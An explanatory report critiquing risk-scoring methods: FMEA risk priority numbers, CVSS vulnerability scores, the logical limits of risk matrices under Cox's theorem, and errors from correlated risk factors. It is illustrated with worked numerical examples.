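In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011), the statistician Donald Wheeler describes two very different faults that both score 360 on the car industry's scales. One makes the car dangerous without warning, affects about one vehicle in three, and has a moderately high chance of being detected during design (10 × 9 × 4). The other spoils the fit and finish of about one vehicle in three and cannot be detected during design (4 × 9 × 10). A score of 360 is higher than the scores of 862 of the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings, although it looks low.

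Other formulas can remove gaps or ties without improving the ranking. Ciani and colleagues compare several. Adding the three ratings gives every whole number from 3 to 30, but as many as 75 combinations share a total. Raising 3 to the power of each rating and adding the results gives 220 different values, but they run up to 177,147 and are hard to interpret. Neither formula separates the catastrophe from the inconvenience, since any formula that treats the three ratings alike gives 10, 6, 2 and 2, 6, 10 the same score. Ciani and colleagues conclude that the ordinary RPN is still suitable in many real cases, given the drawbacks of the alternatives. Counting gaps and ties is a poor way to choose a formula. Adding produces the most ties, yet the 2018 edition of the international FMEA standard, IEC 60812, includes it for ratings on logarithmic scales, where adding is correct if the steps are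 even.

Bowles's objection to multiplying ordinal ratings is the most serious of the four, and it affects a larger share of comparisons with three ten-point scales than on a five-by-five grid. Dominance determines the order of two-thirds of all pairs of cells on the grid, but only 165,375 of the 499,500 pairs of combinations, or about a third, with the three scales. The order of the remaining pairs can depend on the numbers chosen for the categories.

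Wheeler calls RPNs "utter and complete nonsense" for this reason, though he accepts the three ratings themselves and thinks an FMEA is worth doing at the design stage, when there are no data. He recommends writing the ratings as a three-digit code, with severity first, then occurrence, then detection. Sorting by the code needs no arithmetic. It is a clear policy but an extreme one, because it gives severity absolute priority. One of his readers asked whether a failure coded 811 is really a higher risk than one coded 799. The first is slightly more severe but very rare and easy to catch, while the second is common and nearly undetectable. Another reader pointed out that work at 1,000 feet is more dangerous than work at 10 feet, but a company with 60 incidents a month at 10 feet should probably start there.

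### A radiotherapy report that keeps the RPN

Emert and colleagues wrote their report for PTCOG, an international group of proton therapy specialists. They accept the main criticisms of the RPN, including the one about ordinal scales, and add that assessors can struggle to separate occurrence from detection. They say the RPN is "not reliably suited for prioritization", although prioritization is its purpose. They still use it because it is easy to calculate and explain, and because FMEA with RPNs is already common in radiotherapy and has growing support from regulators and professional bodies. They note that the TG-100 scales are strongly non-linear and that they could have used an exponential formula, but they chose the usual product for consistency and convenience.

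Their remedy is to ask a different question. Instead of using RPNs to find the worst failure, they use them to compare three ways of checking a patient's treatment plan: measuring the radiation dose, examining the machine's log files, and recalculating the dose independently. Experts from five proton centres rated 44 possible failures, first with no check and then with each of the three. The change in total score for each check is

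(sum of RPNs with the check ÷ sum of RPNs without it) − 1

Using totals prevents a large percentage change in a trivial failure from dominating the result. The total fell by 40.3 per cent with log files, 34.7 per cent with measurement and 8.5 per cent with recalculation. The authors say that these figures are not estimates of clinical risk. They also say that assessors must use the same scoring rules throughout, that comparisons between methods must start from the same unchecked workflow, that conclusions should rest on broad patterns instead of single RPNs, and that readers should treat the uncertainty as approximate unless someone does a fuller statistical analysis.

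This is more careful than most uses of the RPN, but a common baseline doesn't fix the problem with multiplying the ratings. In a constructed example, two failures both have severity 8, and the percentages on the TG-100 scales are assumed to be exact. Failure 1 has occurrence 9 (5 per cent) and detection 2 (0.2 per cent). Failure 2 has occurrence 4 (0.1 per cent) and detection 5 (2 per cent). Check A lowers the detection rating of failure 1 from 2 to 1 (0.01 per cent), and check B lowers the detection rating of failure 2 from 5 to 2 (0.2 per cent).

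| | No check | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPN of failure 1 | 144 | 72 | 144 |
| RPN of failure 2 | 160 | 160 | 64 |
| Total RPN | 304 | 232 | 208 |
| Change in total RPN | | −24% | −32% |
| Undetected failures per million treatments | 120 | 25 | 102 |
| Change in undetected failures | | −79% | −15% |

Check B looks better by RPN, though check A prevents over five times as many undetected failures. The example meets the first two of the paper's conditions. It has only two failures, whereas errors may partly cancel out over 44, but this isn't guaranteed. In the real study, the gap between log files and measurement is under six percentage points, which is too small to trust without repeating the calculation in a form that respects the scales. The much weaker result for recalculation is more likely to hold. The TG-100 scales already give percentages for occurrence and detection,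 so these could have been multiplied instead.

### How CVSS version 3 scored software flaws

Software security has had similar trouble with gaps and ties. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The CVSS-SIG, the volunteer group that maintains it, says in its history of version 2 that the earlier formulas had "multiplicative equations issues", too few high scores and many flaws with the same score. Statisticians from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped the group revise the formulas.

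Version 3, which came out in 2015, asks an assessor to choose a category for each of eight properties of a flaw and turns the categories into numbers. Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 that let attackers read the memory of web servers, gets these:

| Property | Category | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker must be | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| Complexity of the attack | Low | 0.77 |
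| Privileges the attacker needs | None | 0.85 |
| Action needed from a user | None | 0.85 |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity | None | 0 |
| Loss of availability | None | 0 |

The eighth property, scope, is whether the attack can affect anything beyond the security boundary of the flawed component. Heartbleed's can't, so the formula is

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

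impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0)(1 − 0)] = 3.60

CVSS rounds the sum, 7.48, up to a base score of 7.5, which it rates "high". For flaws that do cross the boundary, CVSS uses a different formula, which includes a term raised to the fifteenth power.

Because exploitability is a product, the effect of changing one rating again depends on the other ratings. If an attack on Heartbleed needed some action from a user, the fourth number would drop to 0.62 and exploitability would fall by 1.05 points. The same change would lower exploitability by only 0.25 points for a flaw that required the attacker to be physically present but was otherwise identical.

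*Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021), by Jonathan Spring, Art Manion and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, objected that the specification turns ordered categories into numbers without justification. For example, it doesn't explain why an attacker on an adjacent network should count as 0.62. Using these numbers also implies comparisons between unrelated things, such as a loss of confidentiality and the complexity of an attack. The specification doesn't justify the equation either. Manion's slides *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017) had already described the procedure as experts ranking severity and then creating "math to fit". The slides also list Heartbleed's score under version 2, which was only 5.0.

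Manion's description is fair. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) reports that the CVSS group described a set of real software flaws, sorted them into five severity levels, and hired mathematicians to find an equation that would score each flaw within the range for its level. The mathematicians couldn't find one that always did, so the specification allows a deviation of 0.5 points.

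### NIST's test of the equation

The best defence of the equation is a study by Mell and colleagues, published by NIST. Its second author, Spring, was also first author of the Carnegie Mellon critique. Mell and colleagues agree that the arithmetic is invalid in most cases, but argue that this is acceptable if people use the scores only to rank flaws. On this view, the equation is a black box that should be judged by whether it produces the order experts want.

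Twelve members of the CVSS group, who all co-wrote the study, compared 66 combinations of ratings, which covered 90 per cent of the flaws that the US National Vulnerability Database had scored with version 3.1. A program showed them two combinations at a time, and they chose whether the two were equally severe or one was more severe or much more severe. The researchers told them to use their own judgement and not the existing scores. The task took 3.5 hours on average.

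On average, two experts disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the pairs, including 14.4 per cent that they put in opposite orders. One expert did the whole task backwards, which the researchers corrected. Another finished in 43 minutes, repeated the exercise, and gave a different answer for 27.9 per cent of the pairs. The researchers merged the twelve sets of judgements by a voting procedure in which a vote for "more severe" and a vote for "less severe" together counted as a vote for "equal". This produced 16 groups ranked by severity.

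Among the sets of scores that fitted this order, the one closest to the real CVSS scores differed from them by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Only one of the 66 combinations fell in the wrong severity band. CVSS gives it 6.8, or "medium", while the fitted score was 7.2, or "high". Repeating the analysis twelve times, leaving out a different expert each time, gave the same average difference, and the largest difference averaged 0.52.

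These results support the order of the scores well, but they are much weaker evidence for the numbers themselves, because the experts never gave any scores. The researchers took the fitted score for each group from the middle of its members' existing CVSS scores, then adjusted it where necessary to keep the groups in order. The 0.13 is therefore the average distance CVSS scores have to move to fit the experts' ranking. It is not evidence that a flaw scoring 8 is twice as severe as one scoring 4, or that "high" should begin at 7.0. The study also left 2,430 combinations with non-zero scores untested, although the equation is meant to score combinations that nobody has judged by hand. The experts started from ratings that were already filled in, so the test does not account for assessors often rating the same flaw differently.

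Agreement with experts does not prove that the experts are right, either. When NIST (2022) published the draft, it asked for sources of data that "could provide ground truth". One possible source is data on whether attackers go on to use a flaw. CVSS does badly by that standard, according to Manion's slides and to *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken*, which reports no correlation between scores and exploitation. Defenders reply that CVSS was never meant to predict exploitation. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), from the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, stresses that base scores measure severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco told CyberScoop that most complaints come from people treating CVSS as a complete solution. That is a reasonable defence of the equation, but not of the organisations that decide what to fix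 by base score alone. The Carnegie Mellon researchers thought too many organisations did this, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*.

### Expert comparisons in version 4

Version 4, which FIRST released in November 2023, drops the old equation and builds its scores from expert comparisons. It allows about 15 million combinations of ratings, including optional ratings for current threats and for the user's own systems. The designers sorted these combinations into 270 sets of roughly similar severity and asked experts to compare the sets. They then ranked the sets from the answers using the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rate players. The gap in Elo points between two sets predicts how often an expert would call the higher-ranked set more severe.

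The designers wanted to keep the familiar bands, such as 9.0 to 10.0 for "critical". Five of the group's more than 30 members marked where they thought the boundaries should fall in the ranking, and the group used the average of their placements. An algorithm then fitted the sets in each band to the available scores, giving sets with similar Elo points the same score.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System: Specification Document* describes a lookup table that gives the score for the most severe combination in each set. Milder combinations score slightly less. The calculator works out a deduction for each group of properties that has a lower set, then subtracts the average of these deductions. For example, if the next set down on one group scores 1 point less, and a flaw is one step milder than the worst case in a set that spans four steps, the deduction for that group is a quarter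 of a point. This still treats the steps as equal, but only for small adjustments, which the designers meant to keep within the uncertainty of the experts' ranking.

Version 4 resolves much of the Carnegie Mellon complaint, because the order of the sets now comes directly from recorded judgements rather than unexplained constants. Ties remain, since 15 million combinations share 101 possible scores, but the designers chose which sets to group together instead of letting multiplication determine the groups. The scores still depend on expert opinion, and the differences between them still don't measure amounts of harm. CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon team where Manion worked, has built its own version of the system as decision tables, which give a severity label from "low" to "critical" instead of a number.

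## What a risk matrix can and cannot rank

The designers of a risk matrix can choose a colour or priority level for each cell, which the assessor looks up instead of multiplying scores. *MIL-STD-882C*, a US Department of Defense safety standard, has two sample matrices of this kind. In one, the standard numbers the 20 cells from 1 (the worst) to 20, by its own account "somewhat arbitrarily". It avoids multiplying because the resulting ties hide information that people need to set priorities.

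The relabelling argument does not apply to a matrix like this, because nobody calculates with the labels. The problem is its rectangular cells, since hazards with the same expected loss lie along a curve.

### Curves of equal expected loss

A company's matrix might cover chances from 0 to 100 per cent a year and losses up to £900,000, with three equal bands on each scale. All hazards with an expected loss of £180,000 lie on the curve *pc* = £180,000, where *p* is the chance and *c* is the loss. The curve runs from a certain loss of £180,000, through a 50 per cent chance of losing £360,000, to a 20 per cent chance of losing £900,000. It always falls from left to right, because a bigger loss has to be less likely for the product to stay the same. The edges of the cells are all horizontal or vertical, so no edge can follow the curve.

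For each cell, the table gives the range of expected losses from the cell's bottom left corner to its top right corner. The reason for the colours comes later.

| Chance per year | Loss of £0–300,000 | Loss of £300,000–600,000 | Loss of £600,000–900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67–100% | Green: £0–300,000 | Yellow: £200,000–600,000 | Red: £400,000–900,000 |
| 33–67% | Green: £0–200,000 | Yellow: £100,000–400,000 | Yellow: £200,000–600,000 |
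| 0–33% | Green: £0–100,000 | Green: £0–200,000 | Green: £0–300,000 |

The £180,000 curve starts in green, crosses the yellow cell in the middle and ends in green again, although all the hazards on it have the same expected loss. The colours can also rank two hazards in the wrong order. A 95 per cent chance of losing £290,000 is green, and a 35 per cent chance of losing £310,000 is yellow. But the green hazard has about two and a half times the expected loss (£275,500 against £108,500).

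Smaller cells would narrow the ranges but not eliminate them, because the top right corner of any cell has a higher chance and a higher loss than the bottom left corner.

### Cox's three conditions

No grid can match expected loss exactly, so Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, looked for weaker conditions that a sensible matrix should still meet. This report gives his three conditions as restated in *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a post on the management blog Eight to Late. A "point" is any combination of a chance and a loss, and its risk is the chance times the loss.

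1. Weak consistency: every point in a red cell has a higher risk than every point in a green cell.
2. Betweenness: every upward-sloping line that starts in a green cell and ends in a red one passes through at least one cell that is neither.
3. Consistent colouring: a cell is red if it contains points with risks at least as high as those in other red cells, and none with risks as low as those in any green cell. A cell is green if it contains points with risks at least as low as those in other green cells, and none with risks as high as those in any red cell. A cell has an intermediate colour only if it lies between a red cell and a green one, or if it contains some points riskier than those in some red cells and others less risky than those in some green cells.

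Weak consistency is a minimal requirement, because a matrix that fails it can't reliably tell its worst hazards from its mildest. Betweenness prevents a small rise in both chance and loss from moving a hazard straight from green to red. Consistent colouring is based on the ideal that equal risks should get the same colour. The £180,000 curve shows why this is impossible, so Cox requires it only for red and green and allows the errors to fall in the intermediate colours.

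### Where the red cells can go

Weak consistency alone rules out many colourings, including any in which a red cell shares an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell lies directly left of a red cell, and their shared edge is at loss *c* and runs from a chance *p*₁ up to a higher chance *p*₂. Near the top of the edge, the green cell contains points with risks as close as we like to *p*₂*c*. Near the bottom, the red cell contains points with risks as close as we like to *p*₁*c*, which is smaller. Some green point is therefore riskier than some red point, which violates weak consistency. The same reasoning works for a horizontal edge, with the chance fixed and the loss varying.

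If the top middle cell of the company's grid were red, a 67 per cent chance of losing £301,000 would be red, with an expected loss of about £202,000. A 99 per cent chance of losing £299,000 would be green, even though its expected loss is higher, at about £296,000.

A red cell also cannot appear in the bottom row or the left column if the bottom left cell is green. Every cell in the bottom row includes chances close to zero, so it contains points with almost no risk, however large the loss. The green corner cell contains points with more risk than these. If the bottom right cell were red, a 1 per cent chance of losing £900,000 would be red with an expected loss of £9,000, while a 30 per cent chance of losing £250,000 would be green with an expected loss of £75,000. The same argument applies to the left column because every cell there includes losses close to zero.

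A matrix therefore needs at least three colours. If every cell were either red or green, at least one red cell would share an edge with a green cell. Even three colours are not enough for a two-by-two grid, because its green bottom left cell touches its red top right cell at the centre, and a diagonal line through that point passes directly from green to red.

With all three conditions in place, Cox proves a theorem about grids of any size:

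- Every cell in the left column and the bottom row is green.
- No cell in the second column from the left or the second row from the bottom is red.

If the left column and bottom row are all green, the second column and second row cannot contain a red cell, because it would share an edge with a green one. Proving that the left column and bottom row are green takes longer and relies on consistent colouring and betweenness.

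On a three-by-three grid, the theorem allows only the top right cell to be red. The middle cell can't be green because it touches the red cell at a corner. The cells to the left of and below the red cell can't be green because they share an edge with it. All three must be yellow, which gives the colouring in the table. A four-by-four grid also has only one possible colouring, with the left column and bottom row green, the block of four cells in the top right corner red, and the rest yellow. According to Krisper, a five-by-five grid with three colours has two possible colourings.

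By contrast, most of the oil industry papers that Thomas and colleagues reviewed did not colour their cells in a logically consistent way, JPT reports, and some had red cells that were less risky than some of their yellow ones. That criticism is about whole cells, but single hazards can be out of order even in Cox's colouring, where a red hazard can have an expected loss of £400,000 and a yellow one nearly £600,000.

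### How many pairs the colours settle

A matrix can meet Cox's conditions and still be uninformative. Two hazards in cells of the same colour are tied, and a yellow hazard may be more or less risky than a green or a red one. Only a comparison between a red hazard and a green one is guaranteed to be right. If a share *r* of the hazards is red and a share *g* is green, the chance that one of two randomly chosen hazards is red and the other green is 2*rg*.

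The next table applies this formula to Cox's colourings, assuming the hazards are spread evenly over grids with equal bands. The five-by-five colouring is the one Krisper reproduces.

| Grid | Red cells | Green cells | Pairs with a guaranteed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 2 × 1/9 × 5/9 = 12% |
| 4 × 4 | 4 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 2 × 4/16 × 7/16 = 22% |
| 5 × 5 | 3 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 2 × 3/25 × 17/25 = 16% |

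In the abstract, Cox gives a lower share for typical matrices, "less than 10%", as an example, without showing the calculation. All three colourings have higher shares than that when hazards are evenly spread, but a real register could easily have one that low. If 5 per cent of a company's hazards were red and 60 per cent green, the matrix would guarantee the order of only 6 per cent of pairs. The highest possible share is 50 per cent, when half the hazards are red and half are green.

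Counting only guaranteed comparisons is a severe test, though. On the three-by-three grid, with hazards again spread evenly, 57 per cent of pairs have different colours. A yellow hazard is usually, though not necessarily, riskier than a green one, and the matrix puts only about 2 per cent of the pairs with different colours in the wrong order. The other 43 per cent of all pairs are ties, which are the matrix's main fault by this measure.

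Much of that success comes from the even spread, which puts many hazards where both factors are high or both are low. These two groups are easy to tell apart, but real lists tend to have few such hazards. Cox warns that a matrix can do worse than chance when more frequent hazards are generally less severe.

### Fuel spills and oil wells

Krisper takes an example of a reversed ranking from Cox's article. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The first spills 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week. At 16 ounces to the pound, that is 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

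The highest of the five frequency levels in *MIL-STD-882C* is "frequent", for events "likely to occur frequently", and both spills arguably qualify. Its severity levels run from "negligible" to "catastrophic". If an ounce of fuel is negligible, the small spills are acceptable after a review under the standard's first sample matrix. If ten pounds is marginal or critical, the larger spill is unacceptable, so the machine that leaks less fuel overall gets the worse rating.

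The severity ratings are an assumption, since the standard requires each programme to decide what "minor" and "major" environmental damage mean. But no choice of thresholds would put the spills in the right order. As long as both are frequent, an assessor who rates each spill separately can't give one ounce a higher severity than ten pounds, so the best possible result is a tie. Weak consistency doesn't prevent the reversal either, because it compares only the highest and lowest priority levels, and "acceptable with review" is the second lowest of four.

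The assessor could avoid this ranking by rating a week's leakage as one event, so a defender of the matrix could blame the description of the hazard. The comparison would then be between 52.5 pounds and ten, and the matrix would either rank the hazards correctly or tie them. But the assessor has to think of doing this, and the standard discourages it by defining severity as the worst credible mishap. Ten pounds of fuel spilled in one place may also do more damage than the same amount in tiny spills. That might justify the ranking, but the assessor would then need a better measure of harm than pounds of fuel.

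The two sample matrices also give different grades to three of the 20 cells. For example, a frequent hazard of marginal severity is "undesirable" instead of "unacceptable" in the second matrix, so a manager may decide to accept it. The standard includes both matrices only as examples, and each programme is supposed to choose its own method.

The matrix misranks the spills because "frequent" has no upper limit and covers both one event a week and 840. This flaw, called range compression, also affects severity. In the drilling matrix used by Thomas and colleagues, the top loss category starts at $20 million. JPT points out that a loss of that size gets the same rating as one of $50 billion, which is 2,500 times as large and roughly what the Macondo blowout cost BP.

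If each has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year, the expected annual losses are $200,000 and $500 million. Judged by expected loss, a safety measure that costs $5 million a year and removes the danger would be a waste of money in the first case and a bargain in the second. The matrix puts both hazards in the same cell. Designers can add more categories at the top, which would help, but the last category will always be open-ended unless they can name the largest possible loss.

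### Uneven bands and extra weight for severity

Cox's restrictions on red cells hold even if risk does not mean expected loss and the bands on each axis are unequal, although one reply to Cox is that the theorem assumes otherwise. The proof about shared edges works for bands of any width and for any measure of risk that rises whenever the chance or the loss rises, such as the chance times the square of the loss, because the risk still increases along the shared edge. Excluding red from the bottom row and left column requires only that the lowest bands reach down to zero, and that a hazard with no chance or no loss has no risk. The lowest likelihood band in Britain's national risk register, "below 0.2%", reaches zero. Logarithmic axes turn the curves of equal expected loss into straight lines, but the lines still slope and cut across the cells.

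The reply is stronger against the three-by-three colouring. Suppose the imaginary company keeps its chance bands but divides losses at £600,000 and £700,000. The top left cell now includes a near-certain loss of almost £600,000, while expected losses in the top right cell start at about £467,000. Colouring the top left cell green and the top right cell red would therefore break weak consistency. A company with uneven bands can't assume that Cox's pattern works, so it has to calculate the range of expected losses in each cell, as in the table above.

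Other users reject expected loss because they want severity to count for more. The company might survive ten losses of £90,000 but go bankrupt after one of £900,000. Suppose it measures risk as the chance times the square of the loss, with the loss expressed as a share of £900,000. Risks in the bottom right cell can then score up to 1/3 × 1² = 0.33, while those in the top right cell start at 2/3 × (2/3)² = 0.30. Cox's colouring would therefore show some hazards as green even though the company considers them worse than some red ones. This is a fair objection to using that colouring everywhere, but it doesn't solve the matrix's ranking problem, because the curves of equal risk change shape but still fall from left to right.

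*The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) makes a similar point using decision theory. Risk is commonly defined by what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the outcome would be. Wall adds how the decision-maker feels about the outcome. On this view, a matrix's colours represent risk only if they come from the decision-maker, and a matrix copied from a standard is meaningless. "Meaningless" is too strong, since almost anyone would agree that a likely catastrophe is worse than an unlikely nuisance. But Wall is right about the cells in between, because data about hazards cannot determine how much extra weight a company should give to severity.

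Wall's example of a weighted matrix, from the US Army, also shows how easily weighting can go wrong. The Army scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequence from 1 to 4, then gives likelihood a weight of 0.4 and consequence a weight of 0.6. Wall says that the Army multiplies the weighted scores, but that would scale every product by 0.24 and leave the ranking unchanged. The numbers in the grid are actually weighted sums, so the weights do affect the ranking. A catastrophe that almost never happens scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8, and a negligible event that is almost certain scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. Multiplying the original scores would give 4 and 5, which reverses the order.

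Research on how people choose doesn't clearly support giving severity extra weight. Wall recommends a model from prospect theory, an account of decisions under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In this model, how bad a loss feels is proportional to the loss raised to a power, which most studies estimate at between 0.5 and 0.8. With a power of 0.7, a loss ten times as large feels only about five times as bad, so severity counts for less than it does in expected loss. A board may have good reasons to be more cautious than that, particularly about deaths or bankruptcy, but it would have to state them as a policy.

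### The matrix as an aid to discussion

Many practitioners accept most of the mathematical criticisms but still want to keep the matrix. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, says that matrices encourage "robust discussion", which can matter more than the rating, and help keep a workshop on track. Talbot carries out security risk assessments and helped build a commercial tool that includes risk matrices. He accepts all of Cox's criticisms but thinks most matter only if an organisation uses a matrix on its own, which he says is rare.

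One of Talbot's replies, that no tool can correctly and unambiguously compare more than a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, doesn't hold up. Suppose a company's estimates of expected loss are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a ten-thousandfold range, and each is within a factor of three of the truth. About 58 per cent of pairs would then differ by more than a factor of nine, so their order must be right. Even if the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, a quarter of pairs would still be certain to be in the right order. The main difficulty is knowing how wrong the estimates could be.

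Adding and multiplying the ratings can rank hazards differently, though Talbot also says that both would give the same priorities. In the later *Yet another article about risk matrices*, Talbot (2023) says instead that multiplying sets matrices up to fail and that organisations can easily avoid it.

His answer on poor resolution is more practical. He finds that lists of several hundred risks usually shrink to between 30 and 50 once someone combines the overlapping ones, and that dealing properly with the top ten tends to take care of the next 20. It then hardly matters whether a risk is third or fourth on the list. This is one consultant's experience, but it is a reasonable way to use a rough tool. With 20 hazards spread evenly over Cox's three-by-three grid, about 82 of the 190 pairs would be ties, and a group could work through the ones that mattered in an afternoon. His approach helps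 less with range compression. If the $20 million loss and the $50 billion loss both make the top ten, people know that both need attention but not how much to spend on each.

Talbot replies that a matrix was never meant to allocate money. Under ISO 31000, the international risk management standard, organisations analyse their risks, then evaluate them, then choose what to do. Many organisations don't keep these steps so separate. Most oil companies require action on every red cell, and the NHS template uses the scores to set priorities. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, a 2022 article on safety at work, similarly finds that organisations often state the meaning of red and green as fixed rules, although the preferred practice is to treat the colours as indicators that help with a decision. Cox comes close to Talbot in concluding that organisations should use matrices "with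 caution" and explain the judgements built into them.

Talbot gives a hypothetical case of how discussion among assessors can change a rating. Someone slips on water from a leaking kitchen pipe and suffers a minor injury. The assessors first call this unlikely. Then they look at past incident reports, find that it has happened more than seven times in ten years, and change the rating to "possible". They also raise the consequence by one level because an internal committee would look into the accident. These changes move the risk from "very low" to "low".

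The conversation clearly did some good, but most of the benefit came from reading the incident reports. The assessors could have written down "seven times in ten years" and skipped the grid. Talbot adds that calling a plumber would probably cost very little, so the company should fix the pipe whatever colour the risk gets on the grid. That decision depends on the cost of the repair, which isn't on either axis. For the fuel spills, too, the useful question is how much fuel each machine leaks in a week, and a form with a field for that amount would lead to a better discussion than one with a field for a severity category.

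Reidar Bratvold, one of Thomas's co-authors, took a similar view. When oil industry practitioners defended matrices as good communication tools, he replied that using them means "having the wrong conversation", according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. He also thought that risk managers did not need over-sophisticated simulations.

Neither side has much evidence on whether matrices improve discussions or decisions. Talbot concedes the lack of research on discussions and points instead to the many successful organisations that use matrices. But unsuccessful organisations may use them just as often, and Talbot found no evidence linking matrices to an organisation's survival either way. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions. Weather services are well placed to run such tests because they issue warnings often and soon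 learn what the weather did. In *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), Taggart and Wilke of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology report that forecasters increasingly use matrices to decide on warnings but have lacked an objective way to check the results. They propose basing the warnings on probability forecasts and scoring them against what happened.

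## Dependence between factors and between hazards

A company could replace its ratings with real probabilities and losses, multiply them correctly, and still misjudge its risks. Critics often blame correlation, a word they use for three separate problems. The factors of one hazard may rise and fall together. Across a register, the more severe hazards may tend to be rarer. Several hazards may occur at once because they share a cause. All three problems can arise with floods, fires and equipment failures, without an attacker.

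### Factors that rise and fall together

Cox's 2008 critique of risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence includes, among the formula's limitations, its failure to adjust for correlations among its factors. The size of the error is easy to derive. Suppose a storm hits a site. Let *V* be the chance that the site's defences fail and *C* the loss if they do. Both depend on conditions at the time, such as the strength of the storm and the state of repair. Writing E[ ] for the average over all these conditions, the covariance of *V* and *C* is

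Cov(*V*, *C*) = E[(*V* − E[*V*])(*C* − E[*C*])]

Multiplying out the brackets gives E[*VC*] − E[*V*]E[*C*], so

E[*VC*] = E[*V*]E[*C*] + Cov(*V*, *C*)

The left-hand side is the expected loss from the storm. An assessor who multiplies the average vulnerability by the average loss gets only the first term on the right. The result is too low if the covariance is positive and too high if it is negative.

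In a constructed example, site 1 is equally likely to be in a bad state, with a vulnerability of 0.9 and a loss of 100, or in a good state, with a vulnerability of 0.1 and no loss. Site 2 always has a vulnerability of 0.6 and a loss of 50.

| | Average vulnerability | Average loss | Product of averages | Covariance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Site 2 | 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

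The product of averages ranks site 2 as the greater risk, but site 1 has one and a half times its expected loss.

Ordinary events can produce positive covariance between factors. A higher storm surge is more likely to overtop a sea wall and also floods the streets behind it more deeply. A winter epidemic can leave a hospital with too few staff to catch mistakes when its patients are frailest.

Covariance can also be negative. Suppose an office fire is equally likely to start by day or by night. By day, 200 people are inside and there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody notices the fire in time. By night, two people are inside and the chance is 50 per cent. Multiplying the averages (0.3 and 101) gives about 30 people trapped per fire, but the true average is 10.5.

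The covariance matters only if the factors vary a lot. Let *ρ* be the correlation between *V* and *C*, and let *s*ᵥ and *s*꜀ be their standard deviations, each divided by its average. Then

E[*VC*] = E[*V*]E[*C*] × (1 + *ρs*ᵥ*s*꜀)

For site 1, *ρ* is 1, *s*ᵥ is 0.8 and *s*꜀ is 1, so the true figure is 1.8 times the product of averages. The correction would be much smaller for an example in Darby's *Evaluating Risk from Acts of Terrorism with Belief and Fuzzy Sets*, which first works through the calculation for random hazards such as earthquakes. The hazard occurs about once in a thousand years. The chance that the system fails averages 3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and a failure kills between 1,000 and 7,000 people, all numbers in that range being equally likely. The product of the averages is 0.12 deaths a year. Even a perfect correlation between the chance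 of failure and the number of deaths would raise this by only 14 per cent. That could reverse the ranking of two hazards whose products were already close, but not of two whose products differed by a factor of two.

### Estimating each factor given the one before

Assessors can avoid the covariance problem by estimating each factor as if the earlier steps had already happened. RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk* defines vulnerability and consequence this way, so multiplying them by the probability of an attack gives exactly the expected damage, however strongly the factors are correlated.

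The method works for site 1. Its defences fail half the time, and nine out of ten failures happen in the bad state. The average loss given a failure is therefore 90, and 0.5 × 90 gives the correct 45. The assessor mistakenly used 50, the average loss over all conditions, including those in which the defences usually hold. NPSA's instruction to rate the likelihood of the chosen consequence, not of the event in general, is a rough version of the same remedy.

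Flood analysts already work this way. The National Academies describe a chain of estimates: how often a river reaches a given flow, how high the water will be at that flow, whether the levee will hold at that height, and how much damage a flood of that extent would do. The numbers below are invented.

| | Moderate flood | Great flood |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that the levee fails | 1% | 50% |
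| Loss if it fails | £10 million | £200 million |
| Expected loss per year | £10,000 | £1 million |

The total is £1.01 million a year. An assessor who averaged over all floods would multiply an 11 per cent chance of a flood by a 5.5 per cent chance of levee failure and a loss of £27 million, and get about £164,000, less than a sixth of the true figure. About five in six levee failures happen in great floods, so the average loss given a failure is £168 million. Using that loss instead of £27 million gives the right total.

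The National Academies considered the DHS models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes near the state of the art, but they rejected threat × vulnerability × consequence as a way to calculate terrorism risk. In one chapter of their review, they go too far by ruling out the simple product whenever the three factors are not independent. In the next chapter, they correctly accept that conditional estimates can capture the dependence and still be multiplied.

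The same chapter warns that feedback, where a decision about one factor changes another, is harder to represent by multiplication. Its table on flood risk gives an example with no adversary, in which better protection encourages people to build on the flood plain and so increases the damage when a flood comes. Suppose a levee cuts the yearly chance of flooding from 4 to 1 per cent, and a flood would cost £100 million. The levee seems to reduce the expected yearly loss from £4 million to £1 million. But if new building raises the cost of a flood to £250 million, the expected loss only falls to £2.5 million. Each product is correct for its own point in time, but the assessor makes an error by updating the vulnerability and keeping the old consequence.

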